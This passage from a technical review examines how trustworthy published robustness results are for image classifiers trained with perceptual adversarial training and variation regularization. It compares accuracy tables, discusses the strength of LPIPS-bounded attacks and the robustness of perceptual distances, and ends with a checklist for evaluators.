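L∞ training lowers clean accuracy by seven to eight points compared with no defence and adds almost no union accuracy. On CIFAR-10, switching from L∞ training to PAT-self lowers clean accuracy by another four points but raises union accuracy by 21. PAT-AlexNet has a much worse trade-off there, with clean accuracy 11 points lower than PAT-self's and union accuracy only six points higher.

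AT-VR has a separate table because its union of attacks includes L∞ at 12/255, a harder test than the 8/255 used for PAT. The table below compares two networks under the same attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Network and source | λ | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, L∞ | 0 | 85.9% | 1.1% |
| | 0.1 | 84.8% | 3.4% |
| | 0.3 | 83.5% | 9.8% |
| | 0.5 | 80.4% | 12.1% |
| | 0.7 | 72.7% | 14.7% |
| ResNet-18, L2 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.3% |
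| | 0.25 | 87.5% | 6.1% |
| | 0.5 | 85.8% | 9.3% |
| | 1 | 85.2% | 11.8% |

The WideResNet's drop in clean accuracy from 85.93% to 72.73% is the largest that Dai and colleagues report for their main AT-VR models, but it comes from the strongest penalty they tried on that network. Setting λ to 0.3 gives almost two thirds of the gain in union accuracy with less than a fifth of the loss in clean accuracy. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers clean accuracy by nearly eight points and adds less than three points of union accuracy. Dai and colleagues suggest that VR lowers clean accuracy because it forces the decision boundary to be smooth, which may prevent the model from fitting some images.

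Clean accuracy drops less with the L2 source. At λ = 1, the ResNet-18 loses about three points of clean accuracy and reaches nearly the same union accuracy as the WideResNet at λ = 0.5.

If the attacks are known in advance, training on all of them can be a better use of compute. A ResNet-18 trained on the largest of the four attacks' losses had a union accuracy of 27.2% and a clean accuracy of 77.8%. The ResNet-18 trained using AT-VR with an L∞ source was worse on both, and the one with an L2 source had higher clean accuracy but less than half the union accuracy. The WideResNet trained on all the attacks had a union accuracy of only 5.0%, though Dai and colleagues think 100 passes through the data may have been too few.

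### When PAT-VR keeps clean accuracy

Adding VR to PAT at a bound of 1.0 did not lower clean accuracy, and at λ = 0.1 accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Dai and colleagues conclude that PAT-VR, unlike AT-VR, generally preserves clean accuracy.

The penalty weights may explain part of the difference. PAT-VR used λ values of at most 0.1, and at λ = 0.1 AT-VR also lowered the WideResNet's clean accuracy by only about one point, although the same λ can have a stronger or weaker effect depending on the source attack. Dai and colleagues tested PAT-VR only on CIFAR-10.

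### The claim that PAT wins on both measures

Laidlaw and colleagues also claim that, on each dataset, at least one PAT model surpasses the Pareto frontier of adversarial training. This frontier consists of the adversarially trained models that no other such model beats on both clean and union accuracy. A PAT model can surpass it by beating just one of these models on both measures.

On ImageNet-100, PAT-AlexNet has 0.4 points higher clean accuracy than L2 training and more than twice the union accuracy. Its clean accuracy is six points lower than that of L∞ training.

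The evidence on CIFAR-10 is weaker. Neither of the main PAT models has higher clean accuracy than L∞ or L2 training. The claim holds only for a variant of PAT-self whose attack keeps the penalty weight fixed. This variant has 85.1% clean accuracy and 8.1% union accuracy, compared with 85.0% and 4.0% for L2 training. The difference in clean accuracy is ten images out of 10,000, so the two are effectively tied on that measure. Training on the average loss over all four attacks does better than the variant on both measures, with 86.8% clean accuracy and 14.7% union accuracy.

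PAT-VR at a bound of 0.5 has a better tradeoff between clean and union accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy of 85.1% is also level with that of L2 training, but its union accuracy is 24.9%. It beats PAT-self on both measures, and also beats training on the largest of the four losses, which has 84.0% clean accuracy and 21.4% union accuracy.

Whether any of these models is worth its lower clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that a share q of the images a classifier meets are attacked, each with whichever of the four attacks works best. Its overall accuracy is then

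$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{union accuracy}$$

On CIFAR-10, PAT-VR with a bound of 0.5 has higher overall accuracy than an undefended network when more than 28% of images are attacked, and higher than L∞ training when more than about 7% are. Raising the bound to 1.0 improves overall accuracy only when more than three quarters of images are attacked. These thresholds are based on weighting all errors equally, so they are too high for a system in which a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary error.

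## How far the evaluations can be trusted

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a model's robustness, because an attack can fail on an image even when some permitted change would fool the model. This is a particular concern with PPGD and LPA, the two LPIPS-bounded test attacks, because their results vary a great deal with their settings.

### Accuracy under PPGD and LPA

The table gives each model's accuracy under the two attacks, with a bound of 0.5 and AlexNet as the distance network. The PAT-VR figures come from Dai and colleagues and the rest from Laidlaw and colleagues.

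| Training | CIFAR-10, PPGD | CIFAR-10, LPA | ImageNet-100, PPGD | ImageNet-100, LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 6.3% | 0.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| All narrow attacks, random choice | 1.8% | 0.1% | 16.1% | 0.2% |
| All narrow attacks, average loss | 10.6% | 1.1% | – | – |
| Manifold regularization | 8.7% | 9.1% | – | – |
| PAT-self | 13.1% | 2.1% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
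| PAT-AlexNet | 26.6% | 9.8% | 31.1% | 1.6% |
| PAT-VR, bound 0.5, λ = 0.1 | 48.7% | 29.7% | – | – |
| PAT-VR, bound 1.0, λ = 0.1 | 56.9% | 30.8% | – | – |

On ImageNet-100, LPA reduces every model's accuracy to almost zero, including models trained on LPIPS-bounded attacks. The PAT models keep about 30% accuracy under PPGD, but LPA finds permitted changes that fool them on nearly all of the images they still classify correctly. PPGD accuracy alone is therefore not a usable measure of robustness.

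LPA can miss adversarial examples too. The model trained with manifold regularization has lower accuracy under PPGD than under LPA, so PPGD must have succeeded on some images where LPA failed. An evaluation should therefore count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks, as *MultiRobustBench* does.

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the model most robust to LPA on each dataset also has the highest union accuracy, and they suggest using LPA as a stand-in for many kinds of attack. The pattern doesn't hold for lower-ranked models. Manifold regularization is over four times as accurate as PAT-self under LPA, yet their union accuracies are within a percentage point of each other.

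### One model, eight scores

Laidlaw and colleagues also attacked one PAT-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 with eight versions of PPGD and LPA. They varied the projection and the network that measures the distance. They set the bound to 0.25 for self-bounded attacks and 0.5 for AlexNet-bounded ones.

| Attack | Distance network | Accuracy, bisection | Accuracy, Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
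| PPGD | Classifier itself | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| PPGD | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | Classifier itself | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |

A paper could honestly report this model's accuracy under LPA as 53.8% or as 2.4%. Switching the projection changes accuracy under AlexNet-bounded PPGD by 16.5 points, even when the attack, bound and distance network stay the same.

Projecting with Newton's method makes the attack stronger when AlexNet measures the LPIPS distance and weaker when the classifier does. One possible reason is that Newton's method undoes the changes that add most to the distance. In a self-bounded attack, these are changes to the classifier's own activations, which may be the ones that fool it. An evaluator can't know in advance which projection will work better and should try both.

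Laidlaw and colleagues also gave StAdv and ReColorAdv 200 steps but PPGD and LPA only 40, because each step of the perceptual attacks takes more computation. LPA runs its 40 steps in each of five rounds, for a total of 200, so only PPGD takes fewer steps overall. The paper does not report whether accuracy keeps falling with more steps, which is the usual way to check that a search has run long enough.

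StAdv and ReColorAdv are each a single gradient search, whereas AutoAttack, which is used for L∞ and L2, combines four attacks. A single search can miss adversarial examples that other attacks find. Dai and colleagues ran the four parts of AutoAttack in sequence on a ResNet-18 trained with VR on L2 attacks, allowing L∞ changes of up to 12/255. The model's accuracy was 18.2% after the first attack, 14.7% after the second and 13.4% after the third, so the first attack alone would have overstated it by almost five points. The published StAdv and ReColorAdv results for PAT and VR don't use an equivalent ensemble, so those scores may be too high by a similar amount or more.

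### What an adaptive test of PAT-VR would add

PAT-VR's best accuracy under LPA is 30.8%, about three times PAT-AlexNet's 9.8%. This is the largest improvement on LPIPS-bounded attacks in the papers covered here, so it needs the closest check.

The comparison is hard to interpret because Dai and colleagues took the 9.8% figure for the original PAT model from the PAT paper instead of attacking that model themselves. Differences between the two groups' attack settings could therefore affect the gap. The PPGD scores show some sign of this. At a training bound of 1.0, accuracy under PPGD is 26.6% for the original PAT model and 56.7% for PAT-VR with λ = 0.05, then barely changes when λ doubles. At a bound of 0.5, where Dai and colleagues trained and tested all the models, adding VR with λ = 0.05 raises PPGD accuracy by only 5.7 points.

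The results at 0.5 are better evidence for VR. Accuracy under LPA rises from 2.2% to 29.7% with λ = 0.1, and the same group measured both figures.

The other difficulty is that training and testing both used AlexNet to compute LPIPS. A model could learn to resist the changes that AlexNet scores as small and still be vulnerable to equally subtle changes that AlexNet scores as large. For plain PAT, training with AlexNet does not seem to help much against AlexNet-bounded attacks. On ImageNet-100, PAT-self did slightly better than PAT-AlexNet under AlexNet-bounded LPA. This result may not carry over to VR, which adds a second search with AlexNet during training.

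VR needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed for the specific defence, because VR may shrink the logits. LPA weighs a loss computed from the logits against an LPIPS penalty, so smaller logits would shrink the loss gradient but leave the penalty gradient unchanged.

The two-pixel example used earlier to explain LPA shows the effect. Just outside the bound, with a penalty weight of 0.1, LPA followed the gradient (0.990, 0.005), which is nearly the ideal direction. If every logit is multiplied by 0.2, the gradient becomes

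$$(0.2-0.0995\times0.1,\;\;0.2-9.95\times0.1)\approx(0.190,\,-0.795)$$

The classifier makes exactly the same decisions as before, yet LPA now mostly undoes the change to the second pixel instead of increasing the change to the first. A weight of 0.02 would restore the old direction, but LPA tries only 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100.

An easy way to check for this is to multiply a PAT-VR model's logits by 5 or 10, run LPA again and see whether accuracy falls. Rescaling can't make the model less robust, so any fall beyond random variation would mean that the original attack was too weak. PPGD avoids the problem because it has no penalty term and sets the length of each step separately.

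Another reason for the check is that VR often raises accuracy much more under PPGD than under LPA. For a ResNet-18 trained on L2 attacks, Dai and colleagues report that VR raised accuracy from 3.7% to 24.2% under PPGD but only from 0.5% to 4.1% under LPA. These figures count an image as correct only if the model also withstands the L2 attack used in training. Part of VR's apparent benefit under PPGD therefore comes from images on which PPGD fails but LPA, a stronger attack, succeeds. An attack stronger than LPA might also reduce the 30.8%.

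ALMA and PWCF are obvious attacks to try, since both did better than LPA in their developers' tests. An evaluator could also make adversarial images against a PAT model without VR and try them on the PAT-VR model, or search within the LPIPS bound without using gradients. If either of these last two methods fooled the model on images where LPA had failed, VR would be causing the gradient search to miss adversarial examples.

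The AutoAttack results for AT-VR models are reassuring for L∞ and L2 attacks, but they do not cover LPIPS-bounded attacks or PAT-VR. PAT-VR's lead over PAT on ImageNet-UA is useful evidence from a separate group, although none of that benchmark's eight main attacks has an LPIPS bound.

### Visible changes with a small LPIPS distance

Even with perfect attacks, the results could be misleading if LPIPS measures visibility badly. If it gives a small distance to a visible change, the bound allows that change and the test is harsher than intended. It could also give a large distance to an invisible change, which would make the test too easy by excluding attacks that the bound should include.

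At a bound of 0.5, viewers noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's, so some of LPA's success might come from its changes being easier to see.

One can check this by comparing attacks at bounds where people noticed them about equally often, as the next table does. Its success rates come from the study of human viewers by Laidlaw and colleagues, who ran each attack against an ImageNet-100 classifier trained to resist that attack.

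| Attack and bound | Pairs that viewers called different | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv, 0.03 | 14% | 14.8% |
| JPEG, 0.125 | 16% | 25.2% |
| StAdv, 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2, 4.71 | 12% | 59.0% |
| PPGD, 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA, 0.25 | 14% | 76.5% |

With its bound halved, LPA is about as visible as the narrow attacks and still succeeds on 76.5% of images, so PAT's weakness against it is mostly real. Comparing attacks at the same bound can be misleading, since the table shows that PPGD at 0.5 is less visible than LPA at 0.25.

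### Invisible changes with a large LPIPS distance

*R-LPIPS* tests for the opposite failure. Its attack changes each pixel value by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, to move the activations as far as possible from those of the original image. After the attack, almost every image in the ImageNet-100 validation set had an LPIPS distance above 0.5, the paper's threshold for a visible difference.

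The experiment shows that someone can deliberately inflate LPIPS with modest pixel changes, but not that people fail to see those changes. A pixel change of 0.05 is about 13/255, and viewers in the PAT study noticed L∞ attacks in 39% of pairs at only 8/255. *R-LPIPS* offers example images, not a study of viewers, to support its claim that the changes are nearly invisible. An LPIPS distance of 0.5 is also not a threshold of visibility, since people missed most PPGD and LPA changes at that bound.

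An LPIPS-bounded test may exclude some subtle changes that fool the classifier, because they also happen to move AlexNet's activations a long way. A model can therefore score well without being robust to them. These large LPIPS distances would be a side effect of fooling the classifier, since raising LPIPS only brings an attack closer to its bound.

### How R-LPIPS is trained, and how PAT fares against it

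R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS trained to resist such manipulation. It fits the channel weights to the same human judgements as ordinary LPIPS, using a small network g that predicts from the two distances which of two patches, x<sub>0</sub> or x<sub>1</sub>, people found closer to the original x. The difference is that an attack alters one of the patches during training:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\;\ell_{ce}\big[g_\theta\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\big),\,h\big]$$

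Here h is the human answer, w is the channel weights, and θ is the weights of g. AlexNet's own weights stay fixed, so training can only reduce the influence of channels that are easy to manipulate, not make AlexNet's features more stable.

The gain in robustness is modest. *R-LPIPS* reports agreement with human answers on six kinds of distortion, before and after an L∞ attack of 8/255 on one patch. Averaged over the six, agreement falls from 69.8% to 59.9% for ordinary LPIPS and from 69.2% to 62.4% for the version trained on L∞ attacks. The training therefore reduces the loss from about ten points to seven.

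The paper then reruns PPGD and LPA on the CIFAR-10 PAT models with R-LPIPS as the distance. The bound is 0.5 for both distances.

| Model | PPGD, LPIPS | PPGD, R-LPIPS | LPA, LPIPS | LPA, R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT-self | 13.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 26.6% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 0.2% |

*R-LPIPS* concludes that PAT is highly vulnerable to attacks bounded by the R-LPIPS distance. But a bound of 0.5 need not allow the same amount of visible change under R-LPIPS as under LPIPS, because the training objective doesn't fix the scale of R-LPIPS. If every channel weight were halved, the distance between any two images would also halve, and the small network g could make the same predictions with different weights. A bound of 0.5 would then allow the same changes to an image as a bound of 1.0 did before.

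The very small R-LPIPS distances that the paper reports for its attacked images could reflect real robustness, a smaller scale or both.

Laidlaw and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by halving the bound when they switched from AlexNet to ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100. For R-LPIPS, one could measure both distances on the same blurred, noisy and compressed images and rescale the bound to match. An even better method would be to show people the attacked images and choose bounds at which they notice the changes equally often. Until someone does this, the drop in PAT's accuracy suggests that robustness may depend on the distance, but doesn't show how much.

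### Distances built to resist attack

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) found the same vulnerability in DreamSim, a newer distance. DreamSim uses three large vision transformers to turn each image into a list of features, and compares the lists by the angle between them. After an attack, an image that looked the same as the original could be as far from it in DreamSim distance as a picture of something else.

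Their own distance, LipSim, has a guarantee. It uses a feature extractor f that is 1-Lipschitz, which means that the features never move further than the pixels do in L2 distance. The features also always have length one. The distance between two images is one minus the dot product of their features, so for any change δ to the first image,

$$\big|d(x_1+\delta,x_2)-d(x_1,x_2)\big|=\big|\big(f(x_1+\delta)-f(x_1)\big)\cdot f(x_2)\big|\le\lVert f(x_1+\delta)-f(x_1)\rVert_2\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

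The first inequality holds because f(x<sub>2</sub>) has length one, and the second because f is 1-Lipschitz.

The same property gives a guarantee for judgements about which of two images is closer to a third. If the third image's distances to the two candidates differ by 0.1 and the candidates' features are 0.5 apart, changing the third image by an L2 distance of less than 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 cannot reverse the judgement.

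To train the extractor, Ghazanfari and colleagues first teach it to imitate DreamSim's features on ImageNet, then fine-tune it on human judgements of similarity.

The guarantee stops a small pixel change from producing a large distance, but it does not stop a visible change from producing a small distance. An extractor that gave every image the same features would satisfy the guarantee, because all its distances would be zero.

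The guarantee is also too weak to be useful for many attacks. LipSim distances can't exceed 2, so an upper bound above 2 adds no information. The L2 attacks in the visibility table above had a bound of 4.71, and most viewers didn't notice them.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, on adversarial images without using labels. It then measures distance with the resulting features. This changes the features themselves, whereas R-LPIPS only reweights them. The paper reports that the new distance outperforms existing ones before any training on human judgements, and matches the best of them after such training while remaining robust.

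It also tests a practical use, filtering out sexual or otherwise unsafe images by comparing them with known examples. A small perturbation completely defeats filters based on standard perceptual distances, while filters based on the robust distance remain highly accurate.

A distance of this kind could be a better basis for the NPTM than AlexNet LPIPS. Researchers would first need to set its bound using human judgments and check that it handles recolouring and warping, because a distance that resists small pixel changes may still handle those poorly.

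### Whether the test attacks were unseen

Even a well-measured score can be misread if the test attacks were not new to the model. Dai and colleagues raise this objection to PAT, whose training threat model they consider broad enough to contain much of the test. PAT-AlexNet probably trained on attacks with about the same LPIPS distance as the average test attack on CIFAR-10, which partly supports their objection.

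In PAT's defence, its training never generated any of the test attacks. A developer who uses PAT does not need to know that smooth warps or uniform colour mappings exist.

The objection also overstates how much containment explains. If the training threat model contains a test attack, accuracy under that attack must be at least as high as accuracy under the worst attack in the threat model. For PAT-AlexNet, that worst-case accuracy is below 9.8%, because LPA already reduces the model to 9.8% at half the training bound. Containment would therefore guarantee almost no accuracy under StAdv, yet the model keeps 64.5%, so its robustness to warping comes from what it learned in training rather than from containment.

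A target can meet the strict definition of an unforeseen adversary by being larger than the source, yet be no harder in practice. For example, adding ReColorAdv to an L∞ source meets the definition but produced no new failures on CIFAR-10.

Dai and colleagues also score PAT-VR by PAT's looser standard, with each attack on its own and no LPIPS-bounded attack in the union. Their own definition would require the target to include the LPIPS source. Adding LPA would reduce PAT-AlexNet's union accuracy from 27.8% to at most 9.8%. PAT-VR's could remain as high as 28.8%, but would be lower if LPA causes errors on images that the model classifies correctly under all the other attacks. VR's advantage might therefore be much clearer under the strict standard than the one-point gain in published union accuracy suggests.

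Both groups could settle much of the dispute by reporting, for each test attack, the share of images that lie outside the training bound and the model's accuracy on those images alone. High accuracy on those images would be hard to explain by saying that training had already covered them.

### Choosing which version of a model to report

Dai and colleagues trained their AT-VR models for 200 passes through the data and reported results from the pass with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. This makes the scores somewhat too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to chance.

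The bias from picking the best of 200 versions is probably small. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 48%, the standard error is about half a point. If all 200 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look about 1.4 points better than it was. Neighbouring versions make mostly the same mistakes, so the actual bias should be smaller. Dai and colleagues selected the models without VR in the same way, so the bias applies to them too. It can't explain gains of 10 to 30 points under StAdv, but it is large enough to matter for the one-point gains that VR often shows on the source attack.

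The choice of which version of a network to evaluate matters more when the methods in a comparison follow different rules. Dai and colleagues compared the best version of AT-VR with the final version, after 100 passes, of a network trained on the largest loss over all the test attacks. This gives AT-VR an advantage, because adversarially trained networks often become less robust late in training. Dai and colleagues used the final version for both PAT-VR and the PAT baseline that they trained themselves.

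If developers choose the penalty weight λ that does best against StAdv and ReColorAdv, those attacks have influenced the model even though it never trained on them. Dai and colleagues reduce this concern by publishing results for every λ they tried, and their main results do not always use the best one. On ImageNette with an L∞ source, for example, they feature a model with a union accuracy of 31.8%, although a stronger penalty reached 34.2%. PAT has a similar problem. Laidlaw and colleagues compared versions of its training attack using the same four attacks as in their main CIFAR-10 results, and PAT's union accuracy is very sensitive to the training bound.

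Repeated training runs show which differences are large enough to trust. Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s with three random seeds. (The paper's checklist mentions only the L∞ source, but its results cover L2 as well.) These are the means and standard deviations:

| Source and λ | Source + StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, no VR | 4.2% ± 0.3 | 2.2% ± 0.3 |
| L∞, λ = 0.5 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 13.4% ± 0.8 |
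| L2, no VR | 1.2% ± 0.5 | 0.5% ± 0.3 |
| L2, λ = 1 | 33.7% ± 5.3 | 11.6% ± 0.4 |

The benefits of VR are much larger than the variation between runs. But accuracy under StAdv has a standard deviation of more than five points in one setting, so a difference of two or three points between single models under that attack is weak evidence that one is better. Most published comparisons of PAT and PAT-VR use single models.

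### A checklist for reviewers

1. Use at least two attacks of different design for each threat model, and count an image as correct only if the model withstands all of them.
2. Add steps and random restarts until accuracy stops falling.
3. State the bound, the distance network and the projection for every LPIPS-bounded attack.
4. Attack the model again with its logits multiplied by a constant, with images crafted against another model, and with a search that uses no gradients.
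5. Measure distance with at least one network that played no part in training.
6. Before comparing attacks under two distances, match their bounds by how often people notice the changes.
7. List every attack used in training or in choosing settings, and report how many test images lie outside the training bound.
8. Choose checkpoints, penalty weights and training bounds on held-out images, with attacks that are not in the final test.
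9. Apply the same selection rule to every method, and repeat the training before interpreting small differences.
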